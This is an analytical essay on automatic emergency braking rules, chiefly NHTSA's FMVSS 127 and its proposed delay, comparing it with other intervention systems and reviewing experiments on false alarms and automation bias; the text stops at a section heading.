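They argued on safety grounds that to avoid all contact at high speed, a car has to start braking earlier. A collision is less certain at that point, because the driver ahead may still turn off or the pedestrian may still step back. The car will therefore brake more often when it doesn't need to, and the car behind may run into it. Toyota said that engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver in front intends to do. The Alliance added a simulation of a pedestrian who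 steps out from behind an obstruction, in which a compliant car has only 0.35 seconds to respond, less time than a human driver following it would need to react.

Part of this follows from simple mechanics. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so to avoid hitting a stationary car, it must start braking at least that long before the predicted impact. With a deceleration of 9 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, that time is 0.62 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.23 seconds at 80 km/h.

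The driver may be planning to swerve instead. Moving 2 metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.82 seconds. At 40 km/h, the system can wait until it is too late to swerve, when it can be almost sure that the driver has made an error. At 80 km/h, it has to brake about 0.4 seconds before that point, when an attentive driver could still be about to overtake. The last moments for braking and swerving coincide at about 53 km/h. Above that speed, the car has to act on weaker evidence of the driver's intention, so the carmakers have identified a real cause of false interventions.

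But the remedy they asked for would barely help. Permitting contact at 10 km/h shortens the braking distance by only 0.43 metres, whatever the car's initial speed. At 80 km/h, that would give the system only 0.02 seconds more to make sure it should brake. Lowering the test's top speed from 80 to 60 km/h would give it 0.31 seconds more.

Allowing failed runs would probably also make more difference than allowing gentle contact. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car at 80 km/h brakes 0.15 seconds too late, it travels 3.3 metres too far and hits the target at about 28 km/h, far above the proposed tolerance. A manufacturer whose cars must pass every run therefore has to make them brake well before the last possible moment. NHTSA answered that manufacturers are responsible for controlling variation between cars,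 as they are under every other safety standard, and that its tests take place in ideal conditions that the rule fully describes.

Volkswagen and Toyota also argued for the tolerance on the grounds that NHTSA already accepted collisions below 10 km/h, where the rule does not require AEB to work. NHTSA replied that starting to brake at 8 km/h is a different task from continuing to brake as the car slows through 8 km/h. Systems have trouble starting to brake at very low speeds, for instance in a crowded car park, and the driver of a slow car has more time to react. NHTSA seems right that neither is a reason for a system to stop braking once it has detected the danger and begun.

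### The regulator's figures

NHTSA called the carmakers' claims about false braking largely speculative. The carmakers had produced no data on how often it would occur under the rule, and NHTSA knew of no source for such data. In its own analysis, NHTSA assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It accepted that the estimated benefit would be smaller without this assumption. But the benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so it thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits.

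NHTSA estimates a cost of $354 million a year and a net benefit of $5.82 to 7.26 billion over the lifetime of the vehicles, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama carried in French. These figures match the ratio. Additional false braking would have to do $5.82 billion of harm for each year's new vehicles to cancel the lower estimate of the net benefit. Elsewhere in its reply, NHTSA values 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death at $179.1 million together. At the same rates and in the same proportions, $5.82 billion corresponds to 32 deaths and about 72,000 injuries, an eighth of all the injuries in American rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. False braking on that scale is hard to imagine, so the rule is very probably better than no rule even if the assumption is badly wrong.

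But the carmakers had asked for a different rule, and the ratio of 17 to 21 cannot show whether NHTSA's version is better than theirs. That comparison depends on how much benefit the ban on contact adds, which NHTSA calculated for pedestrians. A car that hits a pedestrian at less than 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75 per cent chance of causing a minor injury and a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious one or worse. Allowing contact at low speeds would lose $179.1 million of benefit a year, or 4.9 per cent of the total for pedestrians. If the ban caused more additional harm than that through false braking, allowing low-speed contact would be the better choice for pedestrians. The ban is probably still better, because a tolerance that delays braking by a few hundredths of a second can't prevent many false interventions. It is less clear whether the top test speeds are right, since they have much more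 influence on how early a car must brake.

NHTSA's assumption that the rate of false braking would stay the same is also hard to reconcile with its reasons for making the rule. The agency argued that any additional harm from false braking would be insignificant because nearly all new cars already have AEB. Yet it had rejected the voluntary commitment because systems could meet it without working at the speeds where people die. If the rule changes these systems enough to save 362 lives a year, it may also change how often they brake by mistake.

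The carmakers' lack of data weakens their case too, because they are better placed than anyone to collect it. When NHTSA drew up the rule, it considered making cars store data about their activations as an alternative to the false-activation tests, but it kept the tests. A storage requirement might have supplied the figures that both sides lacked.

### Recalls as a limit on false interventions

NHTSA does not claim that two tests are enough to rule out false braking. For cases the tests miss, it relies on its power to investigate safety defects, which can end in a recall. The Alliance called this insufficient and unfair. It argued that false braking would be a side effect of the standard, like the injuries caused by early airbags, which the standard then in force required to inflate with great force. NHTSA had solved that problem by changing the standard.

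NHTSA rejected the comparison between false braking and the early airbags. Those airbags had to deploy forcefully to meet the requirement, whereas no test in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for an empty road. NHTSA likened false braking to airbag inflators that burst, which are engineering failures. It also noted that manufacturers had recalled cars for false braking before, and that the law requires them to remedy an unreasonable risk even if their intentions were good.

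The better comparison depends on the sensors. NHTSA is right if the sensors can tell a real collision course from a harmless one at 80 km/h, because a manufacturer can then pass the tests without more false braking. Otherwise, the manufacturer can pass only by lowering the threshold for braking, which makes more false braking unavoidable.

Case-by-case investigation suits false braking because no short list of track tests could include every scene that triggers it. Truckers, whose heavy vehicles FMVSS 127 does not cover, have reported braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American trucking magazine. But a model that touches the test dummy does not comply and cannot go on sale, while one that brakes for shadows can be on the road for years before an investigation. Manufacturers also have no stated rate of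 false braking to stay below. Engineers therefore have a reason to set the braking threshold lower than they otherwise would. A limit on false braking per million kilometres driven would balance the incentives better, though NHTSA could enforce it only with records from cars in use.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

The Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration froze pending regulations. NHTSA (2025) then delayed the effective date of the clarifications it had made in November. According to the National Law Review, the court suspended the case in February 2025 at the government's request, and the September 2029 deadline stayed in place.

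On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The notice of proposed rulemaking allows 60 days for public comment, and the current deadlines remain the law until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the decision is already final.

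NHTSA's stated reason is that the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. In preliminary tests of cars from the 2025 model year, systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. In 2024, NHTSA had cited rapid progress in tests at 70 km/h as evidence that 2029 was practicable. In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, it says it is uncertain whether the fleet can comply in time. Carmakers make engineering and marketing decisions years before a car goes on sale, and NHTSA fears they could end up with models they cannot certify and therefore cannot sell.

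The proposal also reopens issues that NHTSA had closed two years earlier. It would add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions, which carmakers had requested without success in 2024, and clarify how far a test speed may differ from the specified speed. NHTSA now asks for data on false braking, the risks of unexpected braking and whether the requirements are practicable. It had previously treated the lack of such data as a reason not to change the rule.

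John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, welcomed the proposal but wants substantive changes as well as more time. According to Reuters, he predicts that under the current standard cars would brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models. The Alliance considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead when travelling at 100 km/h.

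Safety groups opposed the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary, since the industry had more than five years to comply and 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying this rule while speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) objected on the same day.

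The 90 per cent figure shows how many cars have the systems, which does not address NHTSA's concern about how well they perform. The comparison with self-driving cars is not decisive either, because those cars can carry far more expensive sensors. Still, NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could mean about 720 more deaths, assuming that no car would meet the standard before it was required to. Whether the delay is justified will depend largely on whether anyone uses the time to measure false braking.

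### Three other specifications

Other requirements divide the risk differently. Regulators or engineers have written them for situations where a driver hits the wrong pedal and the car surges forward, a fighter aircraft is about to fly into the ground, or users trust an AI system too much.

| Specification | Error model | Trigger | Authority | Limit on false interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | The driver brakes too weakly or not at all | An "imminent" collision, which NHTSA leaves undefined | The machine brakes, and the driver has no dedicated off switch | Two track tests, then investigations and recalls |
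| UN pedal-error regulation | The driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake | A full press from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead | The machine, over acceleration only | Mainly the narrowness of the trigger |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | The pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted | The last moment at which an automatic pull-up would clear the ground | The machine, unless the pilot cancels | A higher priority than avoiding the crash |
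| EU AI Act | The person in charge relies too much on the system's output | None | The person | No general figure, but a duty to declare accuracy |

### Pressing the wrong pedal

UN Regulation No. 175, in force since 2025, addresses one error, in which the driver of a stationary car, often in a car park, mistakenly presses the accelerator instead of the brake and drives into whatever is in front. In the test, the car stands 1 metre and then 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must either not reach the obstacle, or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent more slowly than it would have without the system. Japan plans to require such systems on new models of cars with automatic transmission from September 2028.

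The regulation thus permits low-speed contact, which NHTSA refused to allow. Allowing contact is easier to defend when a car starts from rest a metre from a wall, because the system has almost no time or space to act. A crash at 8 km/h is also much better than one at full acceleration.

Many emergency braking systems treat a firm press on the accelerator as an override, a sign that the driver is alert and wants to keep going. The pedal-error system treats the same press as a mistake, because hardly anyone wants full power with an obstacle a metre away. Its designers solved the problem of telling mistakes from deliberate presses by confining the system to situations in which a mistake is far more likely.

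A false intervention also does little harm here, because it only makes a stationary car move off more slowly than the driver wanted. There are exceptions, such as a driver trapped on a level crossing who needs to break through the barrier. But because the trigger is so narrow, a driver who hits the wrong pedal at 30 km/h, or with the obstacle 20 metres away, may get no help from a system that does only what the test requires.

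### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path barely clears the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

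Its designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid the collision. Taken literally, this order would forbid almost any intervention, because a system that never acts does no harm and impedes nobody. The order works because the system waits until only an immediate, violent recovery can prevent a crash. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so nearness to the ground is poor evidence of an error. But a pilot who has still not pulled up by that last moment is almost certainly unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Waiting that long therefore makes p nearly 1 and largely removes the conflict between the second and third requirements.

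Cockpit footage made public in 2016 shows a trainee's aircraft diving faster than sound after he blacked out in a hard turn, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the trainee regained consciousness. A warning would not have helped him, and neither would a system that needed his consent. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Investigators have to judge in each case whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

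Car designers cannot just copy this order of priorities. A good map and the laws of motion are enough to predict a collision with the ground, which does not move, but the car ahead may turn off at any moment. At 80 km/h, a system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will brake too late to stop in time. A rule that put not impeding the driver first would therefore allow some high-speed crashes that earlier braking could have prevented. NHTSA's ban on contact puts preventing the crash first, at least on the test track.

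### Over-reliance in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. These rules treat people mainly as checkers who must catch the system's mistakes and can be expected to miss some.

Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to assess the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review. If hurried recruiters can be expected to reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications, the provider has to consider that risk and cannot rely on a line in the manual that tells recruiters not to do so.

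Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. But the Act sets no threshold for warning a user who accepts every output, and no minimum share of wrong outputs that users must catch. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it sets no general limit on false alarms.

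If NHTSA had written FMVSS 127 in this way, the standard would require carmakers to keep drivers aware that they tend to brake too weakly, and it would have no test with a dummy. Some vagueness is unavoidable because the Act covers too many kinds of system for a single test, but a provider could formally comply with a warning notice that changes nobody's behaviour. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as by face recognition. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This builds a correction into the procedure, though two people who both trust the machine may make the same mistake.

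These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Cars are largely outside these rules because the Act leaves their requirements to separate EU vehicle legislation.

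## Track tests and simulation before release

Before a carmaker sells automatic emergency braking, its engineers can repeatedly stage an emergency on a track with a dummy and count how often the car stops in time. Ordinary driving is much harder to stage because countless harmless scenes might set off the brakes. Engineers therefore learn far more from tests before release about missed interventions than about false ones.

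### How a track test works

The dummy car has to look like a real one to both cameras and radar, and the pedestrian dummy has jointed limbs. The American standard uses the dummy car in three ways.

| What the dummy car does | Test speed with nobody braking | Test speed with a robot on the pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Drives more slowly than the test car | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
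| Drives 12 to 40 metres ahead at the same speed, then brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The braking dummy is the hardest of these. At 80 km/h, a car covers a 12-metre gap in about half a second. If the dummy brakes at 0.5 g and the test car can brake at 9 m/s², the test car must reach full braking within about 1.5 seconds after the dummy starts to slow, before many human drivers would have begun to react.

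In track tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the road, steps out from behind parked vehicles, stands in the lane or walks along it. Testers also run some of these scenes in the dark, once with dipped headlights and once with full beam.

### What the regulator found

In 2020 NHTSA tested cars from model years 2019 and 2020. Many repeatedly avoided the dummies at speeds above those in its test procedures at the time, but none met all the requirements it later adopted. In 2023 it tested six newer models without the driver braking. The table gives their results against the dummy car in daylight, with the difference in speed between car and dummy on impact in brackets.

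| Car | Stationary dummy | Dummy driving at 20 km/h | Dummy braking from 80 km/h, 12 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | No contact up to 80 km/h | No contact | Contact in 3 of 5 runs (3–5 km/h) |
| Mazda CX-90 | Contact in 3 of 3 runs at 70 km/h (21–22 km/h) | Contact in 1 of 5 runs at 80 km/h (9 km/h) | Contact in the only run (22 km/h) |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Contact in 3 of 3 runs at 60 km/h (1–3 km/h) | No contact | Contact in 3 of 3 runs (14–15 km/h) |
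| Ford F-150 Lightning | Contact in 3 of 5 runs at 60 km/h (11–17 km/h) | Contact in 3 of 3 runs at 80 km/h (17–23 km/h) | Contact in 3 of 3 runs (12–13 km/h) |
| Nissan Pathfinder | Contact in the only run at 60 km/h (35 km/h) | Contact in 3 of 4 runs at 70 km/h (13–21 km/h) | Contact in the only run (27 km/h) |
| BMW iX | Contact in 4 of 15 runs at 10–50 km/h (almost full speed) | No contact | No contact |

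The Corolla avoided the dummy in 47 of 50 runs. NHTSA later wrote that one tested vehicle "was able to meet the performance requirements". That overstates the result, because the standard allows no repeat attempts and the Corolla failed three times in the hardest test. But all three impacts were gentle, the car cost less than the market average, and Toyota had not designed it for the new standard. A manufacturer with several years to prepare could probably fix such a small shortfall.

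All three impacts were also below the 10 km/h that carmakers wanted the standard to allow, so the Corolla would have passed every run in the table under that limit.

The BMW's failures are more worrying. In tests at 40 km/h, it struck the stationary dummy at 39 and 40 km/h, so it evidently didn't brake, yet it was the only car to avoid the dummy every time in the hardest test. When testers set its regenerative braking (the drag of the electric motor) to the strongest level, it avoided the stationary dummy in all 30 runs, at speeds up to 80 km/h. NHTSA describes the general benefit of that setting as slight. A little more drag cannot explain why a car that hadn't braked for the dummy now stopped for it, so the improvement may have been luck.

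Five runs are so few that a poor system can pass by luck. A car that hits the dummy 45 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it five times in a row. But a standard that allows no failures over many runs is hard to pass even with a good system. A car that avoids contact in 98 per cent of runs has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without touching the dummy.

### Darkness and pedestrians

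Darkness made little difference in the tests with the dummy car, but a lot in those with the pedestrian dummy. In daylight, all six cars could drive at 55 km/h and avoid a pedestrian dummy standing in the road. On dipped headlights, the Ford could avoid it only at up to 30 km/h and the Nissan at up to 20, but on full beam both could avoid it at 55. When the dummy was moving along the road in the dark, the Nissan hit it at every speed tested, on dipped or full beam. The Corolla again did best, avoiding the dummy at the top test speed in every scene.

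These figures somewhat overstate the cars' performance, because NHTSA reports the highest speed at which each car avoided the dummy. Some cars hit it at 10 km/h and then avoided it at much higher speeds.

### Progress after 2023

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, stopped using an older, slower test in 2022 because nearly every car earned the top rating. According to AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025), the replacement test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h) and uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. The target stands either directly ahead or to one side of the lane.

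In IIHS figures cited by NHTSA, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 per cent in model year 2023 to 56 per cent in model year 2024. Better software probably explains part of this large one-year rise, though IIHS may also have tested a different mix of models. Manufacturers can also tune a system to a testing body's target. Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Make Big Strides in Front Crash Prevention* reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a later round, but some still had trouble at higher speeds and especially with motorcycles.

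The regulator's latest results are less encouraging. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, which NHTSA cited when it proposed a later deadline, cars performed weakly at high speed and in poor light. The announcement contains no figures, so it doesn't show whether cars have improved since 2023. The results are compatible with the rise that IIHS measured, because only 56 per cent of cars passed at 70 km/h, and the American standard goes up to 100 km/h.

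At least one newer car has done better. NHTSA says the 2026 Tesla Model Y built on or after 12 November 2025 was the first vehicle to pass four tests newly added to its consumer ratings, including one of pedestrian braking. As with the Corolla, this shows that the result is possible, but not that other manufacturers can match it by a given date.

Track tests also leave out many of the conditions and road users involved in real crashes. In 2019, 38 per cent of the light vehicles in fatal rear-end crashes in NHTSA's data were on roads with a limit of at least 65 mph (105 km/h). The top test speed is lower than that. The standard also includes no motorcycles or bicycles. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, warns that pedestrian braking may work less well when people wear high-visibility clothing like that of road workers, even though results in standard tests have improved.

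### Replaying recorded crashes

Simulation lets researchers test a system on crashes that really happened. The usual method has five steps:

1. Reconstruct the speed and path of each vehicle in the last seconds before the crash from the investigators' records.
2. Add the correcting system to the car that struck the other, and calculate when it would have warned the driver or braked.
3. Assume how the driver would have responded.
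4. Calculate whether the vehicles would still have collided, at what speed, and with what risk of injury.
5. Weight each case by the number of similar crashes in the country.

*Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning, Brake Assist, and Autonomous Braking Systems in Rear-End Collisions* (Kusano and Gabler, 2012) simulated 1,396 real American crashes, representing about 1.1 million, with a warning alone, a warning with brake assist, and both with automatic braking. The systems prevented only 3.2 to 7.7 per cent of the collisions but reduced the number of belted drivers with moderate to fatal injuries by 29 to 50 per cent, and the benefits grew with each added component. On these figures, the systems would mostly have made crashes less severe, as in the Mercedes-Benz simulator study of drivers who ignored the warning.

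The third step is the weak point, because the crash record shows what the driver did without a warning, and the researcher has to assume what the same driver would have done with one. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 72 km/h, the system warns the driver 2.6 seconds before impact, and the driver brakes at 8 m/s². A driver who reacts in 1 second stops 7 metres short. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the vehicle at 25 km/h, and one who takes 2.5 seconds hits it at 69 km/h. The researcher's choice of reaction time therefore determines whether the simulated warning prevents the crash or barely reduces the impact speed.

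Kusano and Gabler used a range of possible driver reactions instead of a single one, which is more realistic, but the range is still an assumption. People who have just failed to notice a stationary car may react more slowly than the average driver, and some may look at the dashboard to see what is beeping.

Automatic braking depends less on the driver's reaction. In the example above, a system that brakes fully 1.3 seconds before impact prevents the crash even if the driver does nothing. But many systems stop braking when the driver steers or accelerates, so the simulation must assume that the driver does not interfere.

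Later evidence from the road suggests a much larger effect. IIHS estimates that cars with AEB have 50 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes, according to NHTSA, whereas the best simulated system prevented 7.7 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the American database of investigated crashes covered only those in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and milder crashes are probably easier to prevent. Later systems may also brake earlier and harder than the simulated ones. Even so, a forecast of how many crashes AEB would prevent would have been far too low if it had relied on the 2012 figure.

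Replaying crashes cannot reveal false interventions, because every case in the database ended in a crash. Researchers need many records of ordinary driving to find out how often a system brakes unnecessarily.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system brakes falsely once every m miles on average, and that these events occur at random. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−n/m),

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3m. A manufacturer that wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that false braking occurs less than once per 100,000 miles therefore needs about 300,000 miles without any. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the test cars brake falsely once, the requirement rises to about 474,000 miles, and if they do so twice, to 630,000.

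Twenty test cars that each cover 300 miles a day can drive 300,000 miles in 50 days. But one false intervention per 100,000 miles may not be rare enough. At that rate, a typical American driver would experience one about every seven years, and there would be 33 million a year across the country, where people drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2019.

Rear-end crashes are much rarer. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million in 2019, or about one per 1.5 million miles. A system with one false intervention per 100,000 miles would therefore brake falsely about 15 times for every crash it had a chance to prevent. This could still be worthwhile if preventing a crash does more than 15 times as much good as a false intervention does harm, and most false interventions probably do little harm. But a manufacturer that wanted to show its system made no more than one false intervention per crash would have to drive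 about 4.5 million miles without any.

The rule also holds only if the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive. False braking tends to have particular causes, such as a low sun behind a certain kind of bridge, so it is unevenly distributed along the road. Driving a test fleet past the same bridge a thousand times provides little information about other bridges. A software change can also introduce new errors, so strictly speaking the count should restart with every update.

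### Two scenes for false braking

The American standard has two false-activation tests, one with a steel plate and one with parked cars, but neither measures how often false activations happen. Testers run each test with and without pressure on the brake pedal. When the pedal is pressed, they subtract the manual braking before checking whether the system's own braking exceeds the limit. The limit applies only to braking, so a false warning alone doesn't fail the car.

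Both scenes are inexpensive to stage, but they leave out the overpass shadows and guardrails that truckers blame for false braking. According to Land Line, NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane.

More importantly, the test car is the only thing moving in either scene. The carmakers' main objection was about moving traffic, and a system could pass both tests and still brake unnecessarily every time the driver ahead turns off just in time. A test with a dummy car that turns off at the last moment would address this objection, but engineers would have to agree on how late a turn can be and still be harmless.

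### Running the system silently

A manufacturer can test a new system over far more miles than any test fleet drives by installing it in customers' cars with its connection to the brakes disabled. The software processes the sensor data as usual and records each moment when it would have braked. The car then sends the manufacturer a short recording from before and after that moment, along with what the driver did.

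If the system would have braked and the driver carried on safely without braking or swerving, the intervention would probably have been false. If the driver braked hard and the system would have done nothing, the system may have missed a real danger. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each cover 37 miles a day drives 300,000 miles in about two hours and 4.5 million in little more than a day. These miles also include the overtaking drivers and late turns that the track tests leave out.

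In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla described how it planned to introduce radar-based braking. On radar, an overhead road sign or bridge can look like an obstacle in the lane. At first the cars would take no action. They would record where such objects were, compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did, and upload the results. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake gently. They would brake fully only when the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 per cent.

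Tesla published this as a plan, without error rates. The 99.99 per cent threshold for intervening is also hard to justify. Under the rule p > C / (B + C), it would mean that a false intervention does 9,999 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. More likely, the company did not fully trust its estimates of certainty and chose a very high figure to be safe. A list of harmless places has a weakness too, because a lorry may break down under a bridge where the cars have learned not to brake.

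Manufacturers can keep the recordings and run later versions of the software on them. This reduces the need to start counting again after each update, but it works only up to the moment when the new version would have braked. After that, the recording shows a car that didn't brake, so engineers have to simulate the rest.

Silent running has other limits. The cars must already have the right sensors, and someone has to judge the doubtful cases. For example, if a driver brakes half a second after the system would have, nobody can tell from the recording whether the driver was in control or lucky. Silent running also cannot show how drivers respond when the brakes come on by themselves, or whether they pay less attention once they know the system is there.

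## Experiments on how people respond to being corrected

People who use a correcting system may learn to ignore it, follow it when it is wrong, take more risks because it is there, or lose the skill it supports. Experimenters have studied each of these responses, though rarely for more than a few months.

### False alarms

A designer who fears missing a danger will set an alarm to go off at the slightest sign of one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most of these alarms tend to be false, which leads people to trust them less and respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

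People usually respond less often as alarms become less reliable, rather than ignoring them altogether. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those with 50 per cent true alarms responded to about half of all alarms. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none. Matching is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who responds to three alarms in four at random ignores a quarter of the real dangers.

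In the earlier example of a system that checks 10,000 decisions, users who matched in this way would act on only 27 per cent of the true alerts. The system would still be worth having, but its net value would fall from 3,110 to about 480.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled 35 results from 20 studies of people who used imperfect alarms and other diagnostic aids, and examined how performance varied with the aid's reliability. When reliability was below about 70 per cent, people did worse with the aid than without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives the threshold as a range of 70 to 75 per cent.

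A bad aid can do harm because people often don't ignore it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an article on warnings in aircraft cockpits, people may keep relying on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it. This is probably because they have something else to do at the same time, and a poor aid still saves them some effort.

The threshold is easy to misapply, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly. The cockpit article puts the threshold at 75 per cent, or equivalently a d′ of 1.35, where d′ measures how well a detector separates real events from harmless ones. That value describes a detector that catches 75 per cent of real events and raises a false alarm on 25 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, only about 6 per cent of its alerts are true.

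The detector in the earlier example classified 94.9 per cent of decisions correctly, far above the threshold, although nearly three-quarters of its alerts were false. A detector that never raised an alert would score 98 per cent. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had the same difficulty when it looked for an acceptable accuracy for its Conflict Probe, a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The program's measured accuracy could be very high or very low, depending on the method of analysis. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide for laboratory tasks in which events are common, and designers should not apply it to rare errors or to the share of alerts that are true.

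*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend on a good aid less than its reliability warrants, even though they depend more on an aid as it gets more reliable. A person with an excellent aid therefore tends to do better than alone, but worse than the aid would by itself.

### Wrong advice

Automation bias can be stronger than any cry-wolf effect when the advice seems expert. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this on radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to HealthDay (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

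| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall, with 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong.

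These figures probably exaggerate the bias. They compare radiologists' ratings of mammograms that came with correct advice and mammograms that came with wrong advice, but do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without advice. They might have made some of the errors anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system a hospital would knowingly buy.

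*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* shows the same measurement problem. Its participants had an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time, and they agreed with it in 87 per cent of trials, which could reflect either sensible trust or blind obedience. When the aid was wrong, they agreed with it in 71 per cent of trials, which implies about 89 per cent agreement when it was right. This suggests they could tell good advice from bad only somewhat. Even the 71 per cent includes trials in which a person had independently made the same mistake as the aid.

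An AI can mislead people as much by failing to flag a problem as by making a wrong suggestion. In a newer mammography study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers in these cases were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time looking, which helps explain the drop. A checking system that fails to intervene therefore loses the chance to correct an error, and may also cause the person to miss something.

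### Asking for the person's answer first

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others on 199 people who had to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. The second design made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

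Asking people for their own answer before showing them a system's advice doesn't fully protect them from wrong advice. In an older experiment with a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. Asking first also takes time, so it may be practical for a radiologist but not for a driver about to crash. Doctors who consult language models could also answer first, though they often turn to the model because they have no answer yet.

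Two experiments suggest that explaining an aid's advice reduces unjustified distrust more than it reduces automation bias. In the hostile-intentions experiment, an explanation raised people's trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but they agreed with wrong advice just as often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of detail about the reasons for a recommendation. With more detail, people accepted 94 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 88 per cent, and a less reliable aid no longer made them reject good advice. The extra detail had no overall effect on how often they rejected bad advice.

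### Antilock brakes and the Munich taxis

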